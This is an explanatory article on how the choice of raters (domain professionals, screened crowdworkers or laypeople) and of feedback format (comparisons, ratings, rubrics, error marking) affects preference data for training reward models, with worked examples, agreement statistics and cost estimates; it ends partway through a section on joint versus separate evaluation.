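# Rater expertise and feedback format in preference data collection

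## Preference labels, raters and measures of quality

Preference data are records of people's opinions of text written by language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and researchers use these data to train models to give answers that people judge good, and to measure which of several models answers better. Whoever collects the data must decide who will judge the text and what to ask them. The judges may be practising lawyers or paid members of the public. They may be asked which of two answers is better, or asked for a mark out of five, a scored checklist or a probability.

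The choice of raters and the choice of feedback format both get little attention. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) complains that the field treats the identity of its raters as an implementation detail. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain that people who build benchmarks (standard tests for models) rarely justify the format they use. The two choices may also depend on each other, since a format that suits a lawyer could be wrong for a layperson.

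### From a judgment to a training signal

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it starts from a model that can already follow instructions. It then goes roughly like this:

1. The developers take a prompt, meaning a user's request, and have the model write two or more candidate answers.
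2. A rater reads the answers and gives a label, for instance "the first is better".
3. The developers gather thousands of such labels and train a reward model on them. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it puts out one number per answer instead of text.
4. The original model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

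Raters influence step 4 only through the reward model, so a habit they shared in step 2, such as favoring long answers, can appear in answers to prompts that no rater ever saw. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, and developers can train on the results instead of human labels. Human labels matter most where no such check exists; *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing an engaging story.

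### One prompt and six kinds of label

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, asks a model whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The model produces two answers.

*Answer A:* "It's better not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they raise your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual alternative. If you need it for more than a few days, the clinic that monitors you should know."

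*Answer B:* "Yes, that's fine! Take 200–400 mg with food, drink plenty of water and rest somewhere dark and quiet. If the headache is still there after three days, see your doctor."

Answer A is right and answer B is dangerous. A pharmacist might label the pair as follows.

| Feedback format | Question to the rater | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which answer is better? | A |
| Comparison with strength | Which is better, and by how much? | A is much better |
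| Rating | How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? | A: 4; B: 1 |
| Rubric | Does it warn of bleeding (+4)? Name a safer painkiller (+2)? Say when to seek advice (+1)? Recommend something unsafe (−5)? | A: 7; B: −4 |
| Marked errors | Which passages are wrong, and how badly? | A: none; B: "Yes, that's fine!" and the dose, both severe |
| Probability | How likely is it that A is the better answer? | 0.98 |

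The details vary by project. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The two middle grades rated one response "slightly better", and there was no option for a tie, though annotators could indicate that neither response was valid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the previous edition from the same group, explains that ties were left out to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Yang and colleagues' rubrics for legal work award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct points for invented facts or irrelevant material.

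Error marking comes mainly from machine translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) covers the field's two common schemes, MQM and ESA, in which annotators highlight faulty passages. MQM computes a score from the type and severity of the errors, while in ESA the annotator also gives an overall score. Probabilities are the rarest format in preference work, but one can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that claims given 90% turn out true about nine times in ten.

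*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes relative judgments as "natural for preference expression but less informative" and absolute ones as more informative but harder to collect. A bare comparison doesn't record how good the chosen answer is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Ratings can miss a preference between two answers with the same score. The annotators of HelpSteer2 rated each answer for helpfulness and then compared the two. Where both had the same rating, Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the two kinds of label were closely correlated (0.90), probably partly because the same person gave both in one sitting.

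### How a comparison becomes a score

A reward model can learn from ratings directly, by predicting the number and shrinking the squared error. Comparisons need an extra step, because a rater who picks A has not given a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

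$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to both scores does not change the result, which expresses mathematically Lambert's point that a comparison establishes only how two answers stand relative to each other.

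Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more likely under the model. The penalty for one comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1.5 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.20 when the rater picks A and 1.70 when the rater picks B, so labels that contradict the current scores change them the most.

Now let many raters judge the same pair, and let a share $q$ of them pick A. The average penalty is lowest where the predicted probability equals $q$, which means a gap of $\ln(q/(1-q))$. If nine pharmacists in ten prefer the warning about warfarin, a reward model free to fit this pair settles on a gap of 2.2 in favour of A. If eight laypeople in ten prefer the friendlier reply, it settles on 1.4 in favour of B. Nothing in the formula asks who the raters were. (Extensions that estimate a reliability for each rater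 exist, but the plain model counts every vote alike.)

Reward model training can use the strength of a preference in more than one way. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two answers' scores, so that the reward model had to separate the scores more when the preference was strong. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

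Their experiment is also one of the few that trained reward models on both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The model trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5, and the one trained on comparisons weighted by strength of preference scored 92.7. Further training the ratings model on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7. The differences are small and come from general-purpose prompts and a single pool of raters.

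### Who counts as an expert

A *domain professional*, such as a lawyer judging a legal memo, practises in the output's field or has advanced training in it. A *lay annotator* has no training in the field and usually does paid piecework on a crowdsourcing platform. A *screened crowdworker* falls between the two, recruited from such a platform but required to pass a test or hold a degree. These categories depend on the task, so a cardiologist who judges a contract clause is a lay annotator.

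Published datasets use the word "expert" for both domain professionals and screened crowdworkers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on real work from 44 occupations, set a strict standard. It required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and its recruits averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The 51 practising lawyers in JudgmentBench had between 3 and 35 years of experience. *ExpertQA* (2023) also used professionals, although it recruited its 484 participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. It asked for formal education in the field and three years of work in it.

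Other papers set a much lower, or simply different, standard for expertise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that researchers often use to contrast experts with the crowd, classified Prolific workers by whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. The "specialists" for HelpSteer3-Preference needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for foreign languages. The expert annotators of *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding model output is in 47 languages, had passed a 30-minute language interview. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the experts are three of the paper's own authors, two of them senior professors of communication. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the expert is one PhD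 student who had done the labelling task before. That student fits the definition in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), which bases expertise on domain knowledge *or* earlier experience with the task. The two are not interchangeable, since someone who has labelled ten thousand legal memos knows the labelling guide very well but may know little law.

Relying on self-declared expertise is the weakest way to screen raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had raters decide whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several, a task with known answers. Self-declared experts in English language got 68.5% right, other crowdworkers 69.0%, and local students of English 80.8%. The platform's wording probably explains why the self-declared experts did no better than other crowdworkers, since it did not make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. A study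 can therefore find no benefit from expertise because of how its recruitment form was worded.

Papers do not always make clear what kind of expert their raters were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology. The papers gave some information about the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but about their training for only 18.7%. When people coded a separate set of 41 papers by hand, expertise was among the items they agreed on less, because the descriptions were too vague.

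### Agreement

Agreement is how often raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is the raw percentage: in GDPval, professionals who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. The trouble with raw percentages is that people agree by luck too. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, asks how much of the room above luck the raters used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

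Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In *MKA* (2026), an automated grader and human raters passed or failed the same pieces of work on a list of criteria. One side gave a pass 69.1% of the time and the other 69.9%, so chance agreement is $0.691 \times 0.699 + 0.309 \times 0.301 = 0.576$. Observed agreement was 96.2%, which gives a kappa of $(0.962-0.576)/(1-0.576)$, or about 0.91. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a specialist matched the majority of crowdworkers on 88.3% of items about hate speech on TikTok, but kappa was only 0.73.

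The gap between percentage agreement and kappa grows when one label is very common. If two raters each pass 95% of answers, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% yields a kappa of 0.16. Kunilovskaya and colleagues saw this effect with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing labels. Several of their categories had high percentage agreement but a low alpha because nearly every paper had the same value.

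Researchers can also raise measured agreement by discarding some of the labels after collecting them. The raw preferences in HelpSteer2 had a weighted kappa, which gives larger disagreements more weight, of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar labels for each task and dropped tasks where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average preference of zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering may well be sensible for training a reward model, but the final kappa is a poor measure of how well people agree on which answer is better.

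The measured effect of changing raters also depends on whether labels are compared individually or averaged by model. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two screened "experts" agreed with each other and the two ordinary crowdworkers also agreed with each other. At the item level, where each comparison is considered separately, the two pools gave different labels in 23.6% of cases and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. At the system level, where results are averaged over all of a model's responses, the two pools ranked the six models identically. Jha attributes much of this agreement to the small number of models, and estimates that with ten models, changing raters would shift at least one rank with probability 0.86. The item-level figure is the relevant one for training because a reward model learns from individual comparisons.

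### Validity

Validity is how well labels track the quality they are supposed to measure, and agreement between annotators does not establish it. For example, two lay annotators might compare twenty pairs of answers to medical questions like the one about warfarin. Each pair has a short correct answer and a longer, warmer, wrong one, and the wrong answer comes first in half of the pairs. If both annotators always choose the longer answer, they agree on 100% of the pairs and their kappa is 1, but they are wrong on all twenty. Adding more annotators with the same taste would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

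*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share. Low agreement does not necessarily mean that a rater was careless. The three communication scholars who judged empathy sometimes disagreed for good reasons, and their paper concludes that expert labels should not be treated as ground truth.

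Testing validity takes some standard from outside the labels. There are three main candidates.

Raters can be tested on items with known answers. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much raters' scores can differ on such a test. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right, while highly skilled people from outside it got 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question with free use of the web. Guessing would get 25%. The experts' score rises to 74% if questions where they later spotted a flaw are excluded, so "known" answers need checking too. How the items were selected also matters. GPQA's Diamond subset keeps only questions that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong, so using it to compare experts with outsiders would be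 circular.

Where no answer key exists, researchers can produce outputs that they have reason to think differ in quality, then check whether raters rank them in the expected order. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal documents under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and judgment. Such deliberate differences may not resemble real ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, objects that the instructions changed all the dimensions together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address. The better documents were also longer. The JudgmentBench team reversed which document was longer in 300 pairs, had lawyers judge the pairs again, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in picking the better document was associated with length. They add that some of that length may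 reflect quality in legal writing.

Later outcomes can show whether a forecast was right, and a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. In other fields, the outcome depends too much on things besides the quality of the work being rated. Yang and colleagues considered asking lawyers which of two briefs came from the winning side, but rejected the idea because bad facts or clear law can decide a case even when the losing side wrote the better brief. Raters who predicted the winner well might just be good at predicting how judges rule.

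### When format and expertise interact

Suppose now that a team has a standard it trusts and measures how often labels are correct for two kinds of rater under two formats. All the numbers here are invented. In the first case, expertise and format each help on their own:

| | Comparison | Rubric | Gain from rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Domain professionals | 75% | 81% | +6 |

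Professionals are 15 points better under either format, and the rubric adds 6 points whoever uses it. The team can choose its raters and its format separately. In the second case it cannot:

| | Comparison | Rubric | Gain from rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| Domain professionals | 82% | 76% | −6 |

This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the format differs between kinds of rater. Its size is the difference between the two gains, here 18 points. A checklist might help laypeople see what to look for and keep professionals from using what they know beyond the list. But the figures are made up, and the opposite pattern is just as easy to explain, because professionals can apply technical criteria that laypeople misread.

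An interaction can occur even when the same format is best for every rater. If the rubric took laypeople from 60% to 72% and professionals from 90% to 95%, the gains would differ, but the rubric would still be the right choice for both. Which group gained more would depend on the scale. Laypeople would gain more in percentage points (12 against 5), but professionals would gain more in log-odds (0.75 against 0.54), the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model works. A reversal like the one in the second table would remain under any change of scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones.

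Detecting a reversal requires data from two rater pools, each using both formats, with all four combinations measured against the same standard. None of the datasets described so far includes all four. JudgmentBench and HelpSteer2 each use two formats but only one pool of raters, lawyers in the first and crowdworkers in the second. MultiPref has two pools but only one format, and it has no outside standard to show which pool was right when they preferred different responses.

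## Deciding whether the task needs professionals

Domain professionals cost more than lay annotators and are harder to find, so a team should hire them only if their labels would be better. It can test this by giving both groups the same outputs and feedback format, then comparing their labels.

### Changing the raters in MultiPref

Few public datasets allow this comparison. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened crowdworkers, labeled "experts", judged each pair of answers on the same five-point scale. The dataset's creators assumed that raters within a group do not vary and left that variation for others to study. Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The ordinary crowdworkers were probably not much more consistent, since they agreed with each other on only 55% of the items on which the experts agreed.

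When a group of two raters splits, it has no majority, so an analyst needs a rule for breaking ties. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the rule. Jha's main figure of 9.2% doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule because it covers only items on which both groups were unanimous. Those items are easier, so Jha treats the figure as a lower bound on the disagreement rate.

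It is tempting to read that figure as the effect of expertise, but some reversals would occur even if the two groups were identical. Suppose that 80% of all raters, expert or not, prefer answer A to answer B. Two raters will both pick A with probability 0.64 and both pick B with probability 0.04, so a pair is unanimous with probability 0.68. Among items where two such pairs are each unanimous, they name opposite winners in

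$$\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04}{0.68^2} \approx 11\%$$

of cases. Jha gives no baseline of this kind, and two raters per group are too few to measure one directly. On MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, the same method found reversals on 8.5% of 246 items, although there the two groups were the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited. The reanalysis therefore shows that changing the raters changes many labels, but not that expertise is the reason.

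Both groups still ranked the six models identically, but a longer ranking would be less stable. Changing the raters shifted the models' win rates by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models 4.3 points apart have about a 5% chance of swapping. One pair in the actual ranking was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but happened to stay in order.

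If ten models are spread over the same 20-point range, neighbours are 2.2 points apart and each of the nine neighbouring pairs has roughly a one in five chance of swapping, which is why at least one change is so likely. With twenty models, a change is practically certain. These probabilities are rough, since they assume independent and normally distributed shifts and are based on six models. They are also not fully consistent with each other. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model moved in 28% of runs, less than the 38% for a single pair.

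### Model judges and the crowd

Many teams now have a language model judge the outputs, and justify this by showing that the judge agrees with human labels. How well it agrees depends on whose labels they use. Jha had three openly available models judge a sample of MultiPref in both orders of presentation, and each agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on items where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The gaps were smaller when Jha included the other items, and for two of the three judges the margin of error then included a gap of zero.

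The cause of the gap is unclear. Jha first attributed it to noise in the labels, but withdrew this explanation because noise should have made the gap largest for the most consistent judge, and that judge had the smallest. The judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from training data that crowdworkers had labelled, but Jha could not test this. The order of the answers mattered more than the choice of human raters, since swapping the answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items.

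*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap with real professionals. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users for each field chose which of two answers to questions about diet or mental health was better overall. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the lay users 80% of the time, with the dietitians 64% and with the psychologists 60%. Each field had only 25 questions, so the gaps amount to four or five questions.

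The raters' reasons are more informative. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist said it was harmful to tell someone what disorder they likely had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for being detailed. The professionals also valued clarity, but to them it often meant leaving things out to avoid overwhelming a client.

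*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a legal study, asked eight models survey questions about consent to contract terms that both laypeople and legal professionals had answered. Most of the models' answers were closer to the laypeople's than to the professionals'. A team that cannot afford professionals should therefore not assume that a model judge can replace them, even if it closely matches laypeople.

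### What professionals notice

The clearest evidence that training changes judgments when the format stays the same comes from creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed pairs of short excerpts, one by a human writer and one by a model, to 28 readers from leading graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Nobody knew which was which. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers chose the model's excerpt as better written about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages follow from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

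The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works, and both groups came to prefer its writing, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar change in majority votes, with the gap between experts and laypeople in how often they preferred the human text falling from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The extra training seems to have removed clichés and other habits that trained readers disliked and general readers tolerated. The value of professional raters can therefore depend on a particular model's faults, and a team should check again whether it needs them when the model changes. However, the trained readers had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may have shared tastes with colleagues from similar programmes.

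Factual errors in medical answers are harder to spot than clichés. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians check a model's answers to 150 questions from patients, and 44% of the answers were classed as low-accuracy based on the physicians' judgments. Laypeople who did not know the source found these low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as answers written by doctors, and were inclined to follow them. The doctors' and the model's answers were about equally long, so length does not explain this result.

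That study shows that laypeople miss errors physicians can find, but the two groups answered different questions. They also did in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), where five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers. The physicians distinguished between the three models and the laypeople hardly did, but the physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, suggest that lay satisfaction does not always follow quality as clinicians see it, because satisfaction was highest for cardiology answers and quality was highest for endocrinology answers. But the satisfaction scores, 4.09 and 4.00 with standard errors of 0.14 and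 0.19, are too close to rank the two specialties.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience each compared physicians' replies to the same 70 real queries about medicines with replies from ChatGPT 3.5. The clinicians agreed almost completely on which reply was better, but only weakly on which replies contained factual errors. With one clinician at each level, the effect of experience can't be separated from individual habits, and ChatGPT 3.5 was weak enough to make the choice easy. Still, finding the errors in an answer may take more expertise than picking the better of two. If so, the feedback format would partly determine whom to hire.

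Professionals who can spot errors do not always choose answers for their accuracy. *MedArena* (2026) is a website where clinicians put their own questions to two models and pick the better answer. They explained their choices by depth, detail and clarity more often than by factual accuracy, perhaps because both answers were usually accurate. A team that is paying clinicians to check facts should still ask them specifically about accuracy.

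The legal evidence is thinner. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on advice from lawyers. No lawyers rated the advice, so the study cannot show whether the laypeople chose badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) better illustrates what they might miss. It tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The examiners thought highly of the style and language, and the judgments looked correct at first glance even to them. They then found citations of statutes that do not exist, and gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. A lawyer who only skimmed these judgments might have passed them too, so hiring professionals helps only if they have time to check.

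### When laypeople may be the better raters

The examples so far assume that professionals have the right standard. Judgments of empathy show why this is not always safe. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the three communication scholars and a set of crowdworkers answered the same 21 questions about 200 conversations in which one person tried to support another. Pairs of scholars had a median kappa of 0.58. Between the scholars' median rating and the crowd's average rating it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the results for the 21 questions have a median of 0.33.)

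The crowdworkers gave higher ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, they often missed brush-offs such as "Yea, we all wish things were different". In 48% of the cases where the scholars found a supporter dismissive, at least one crowdworker had read the reply as validating or understanding.

However, in one set of conversations, the people seeking support had also rated the replies, and their ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the scholars' on six of nine questions. The paper suggests that politeness may have inflated both the seekers' and the crowd's ratings. Even so, the choice of raters depends on what the team wants to know. A communication scholar can better judge whether a reply follows the principles of good support, while a layperson may be better at predicting whether it will make the recipient feel supported.

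When a user seeks emotional support, how the model behaves towards them matters as well as whether they feel supported. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a model answered requests for emotional support in three ways: in its default manner, as a friend and as a therapist. The replies treated the user substantially differently, including in how much they endorsed or reframed what the user had said, but lay raters gave them nearly equal helpfulness scores (2.73, 2.87 and 2.78). A developer worried that a chatbot endorses too much would learn little from those scores.

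Users and professionals sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and licensed therapists both rated a model's answers above those of human therapists. Both groups were still reluctant to act on their ratings. Of the users, 76% would still rather ask a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a model to patients for general information.

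Trained raters can differ from the crowd even when a task requires no specialist subject knowledge. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which crowd ratings of summaries did not correlate with expert ratings. The relevant expertise was in language and in judging summaries.

### Tasks that allow expertise

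Some professionals may not judge much better than laypeople because their work gives them little chance to learn. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why decision researchers had found experts biased and error-prone while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in nearly every way. The decision researchers had mainly studied experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts on static subjects, such as physics. In Shanteau's theory, competence requires knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skills to make hard decisions, good strategies for making them, and a task with suitable characteristics.

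A task is suited to professionals when what they judge is stable, similar cases recur, and they find out afterwards whether they were right. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts and analyse those objectively. Weather forecasters and grain inspectors work under such conditions, while parole officers mostly do not.

The same job can include some tasks on which professionals get feedback and others on which they don't. Whether a statute exists is a stable fact that anyone with the right database can check, and a lawyer who gets it wrong in court will find out. But the lawyer will never learn whether a brief would have persuaded a different judge. Years of experience are a poor guide without feedback, so a team should ask what feedback a profession gets on the particular quality it wants rated.

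The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is a way to test individual raters when no answer key exists. It rests on the idea that an expert should give different scores to things that differ, and similar scores to the same thing seen twice:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Discrimination is the variance between items' average scores, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated scores for the same item. Suppose a pharmacist and a lay annotator each score four answers about drug interactions from 1 to 10, then do so again two weeks later.

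| | Pharmacist | Lay annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9, 8 | 7, 5 |
| Answer 2 | 2, 3 | 6, 8 |
| Answer 3 | 7, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Answer 4 | 4, 5 | 5, 7 |

The pharmacist's averages are 8.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 4.5, with an overall mean of 5.5. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 20. Multiplying by 2, because there are two scores per answer, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of answers, gives a discrimination of 13.3. The two scores for each answer are 1 point apart, so their variance is 0.5. The pharmacist's CWS is therefore 13.3/0.5, or 26.7.

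The lay annotator's averages are 6, 7, 5 and 6, so the squared distances add up to 2 and discrimination is 1.33. The repeated scores are 2 points apart, which gives a variance of 2 and a CWS of 0.67. Random scores would typically give a CWS of around 1, so this annotator shows no sign of telling the answers apart.

A high CWS does not prove that a rater is right. Subtracting each of the pharmacist's scores from 11 gives the worst answers the best marks but leaves the index at 26.7. A rater who consistently rewards length would also score well. A team can use the index to rule raters out, but to choose among those who remain, it needs items whose errors it already knows.

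### Partial expertise and screening

A team might save money by hiring people who know something about the field but aren't professionals. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, call them quasi-experts and tested them on two tasks. In the first, 10 professional writers, 41 quasi-experts and 106 college students scored 205 short stories for creativity. The quasi-experts were English teachers, trainee teachers and students of creativity research. Their average scores correlated at 0.89 with the writers'. The correlation was 0.72 for all 106 students together, but averaged only 0.56 for random groups of ten students.

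Pooling many lay ratings does not always bring them close to expert ratings. In earlier work that Kaufman and colleagues describe, more than 100 students rated poems. Their pooled scores were highly reliable (0.94), meaning that another group of the same size would probably have produced much the same result, but they correlated at only 0.22 with poetry experts' scores.

The second task was to rate mousetrap designs. The quasi-experts were first-year engineering students, whose creativity scores correlated at 0.52 with those of experienced engineers and at 0.96 with those of psychology students, so they were in effect lay annotators. The psychology students and engineering students agreed with the engineers about equally well on whether a trap would work (0.79 and 0.78). The need for professionals can therefore vary between questions about the same object. These correlations are imprecise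 because there were only five mousetraps, and the engineering students had only a few months of training.

The stories suggest that English teachers can often replace novelists as judges of student fiction. It would be rash to conclude that law students can replace lawyers. (Professionals differ among themselves too, for instance when a tax lawyer judges a memo on employment law.)

Ordinary screening on crowdsourcing platforms selects mainly for diligence and general ability. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in models that predict human preferences, recruited people on Prolific whose earlier clients had approved at least 99% of their work and who had passed the platform's test for AI tasks. That was reasonable for comparing answers that differed in length, structure, jargon or flattery. The study did not use Prolific for comparisons between vague and specific answers,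 which often required knowledge of the subject. A screening test should cover the knowledge the task requires. The self-declared language experts in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* did no better than other crowdworkers, and a few test sentences with known answers would have exposed them.

### Planting errors and comparing costs

None of these studies can tell a team what it needs for its own outputs, but a small test can.

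1. *List the errors that matter.* Ask a professional what could go wrong in an answer and how much harm it would do. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, the list might include a missed drug interaction, a wrong dose, no advice on when to see a doctor, and a cold tone.
2. *Plant them.* Take sound answers and make a copy of each with one error from the list. Keep the length and tone the same, unless tone is the error. A second professional, who will not take the test, confirms that the original is sound and the copy is not.
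3. *See who finds them.* Give both groups the same items, format, instructions and time. Count the results separately for each kind of error. If the format asks whether an answer contains an error, include clean answers as well, or a rater who objects to everything will get a perfect score.
4. *Compare the costs.* Work out what the team would pay for each additional correct label.

The rates in a 2024 academic study by Szymanski and colleagues can illustrate the last step. The study paid lay users $12 an hour and gave each professional a $75 gift card for judging 25 pairs, or $3 a pair. These rates come from one study, so a company recruiting specialists would need its own quotes. If a lay annotator judges 20 pairs an hour, each pair costs 60 cents, and a professional costs $2.40 more. If professionals prefer the sound answer in 90% of the test pairs and laypeople in 62%, hiring a professional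 raises the chance of a correct label by 28 percentage points. Each additional correct label then costs about $8.57.

The team could instead buy more lay votes for each pair. If every vote were independent and had the same 62% chance of being right, a majority vote of 27 laypeople would be right about 90% of the time. That would cost $16.20 a pair, compared with $3 for one professional.

The average of 62% may also combine two different results. Suppose half of the planted errors concern tone and half concern drug interactions. Laypeople might choose correctly in 90% of the tone pairs but only 34% of the interaction pairs, perhaps because a cheerful "yes" is nicer to read than a warning. A majority vote of 27 laypeople would then be right on nearly every tone pair but only about 4% of the interaction pairs. Overall, the vote would be right 52% of the time, compared with 62% for a single layperson.

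If professionals score 90% on both kinds of error, they add no accuracy on tone, so the team can have laypeople make those judgments at 60 cents each. On drug interactions, each additional correct label from a professional costs about $4.29.

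## Comparing answers side by side or rating them one at a time

A team can use a test with planted errors to decide whom to hire, but the results apply only to the feedback format used in the test, because raters who miss an error in one format might catch it in another. The first choice is how many answers to show a rater at once. Raters who see two answers can compare them, but raters who see only one have to judge it against the standard they already have in mind, and a lawyer's idea of a normal legal memo is much more detailed than a layperson's.

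Psychologists call the two arrangements joint and separate evaluation. Most of their studies asked students and shoppers to put prices on goods, so applying the results to annotators who judge text requires some care.

### Two second-hand dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and named a price for each. The rest saw one of them and believed that it was the only music dictionary in the shop. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

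| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

The small dictionary is worth more when people see one book, and the large one is worth more when they see both. The $4 gap between the books seen alone is statistically weak (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions is not (p < 0.001). Hsee explains it like this:

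1. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, with or without another book to look at.
2. Hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary ought to have, so "20,000 entries" means little by itself.
3. A student who sees one book therefore sets the price mainly by its cover.
4. A student who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries as the other. The number now means something and pushes the price up. The cover gains little from the comparison because its meaning was clear already.

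In Hsee's terms, the cover is easy to evaluate independently and the number of entries is hard. If the ranking reverses, the option that is better on the hard attribute should always win when people see both, and the option that is better on the easy attribute should always win when each person sees only one.

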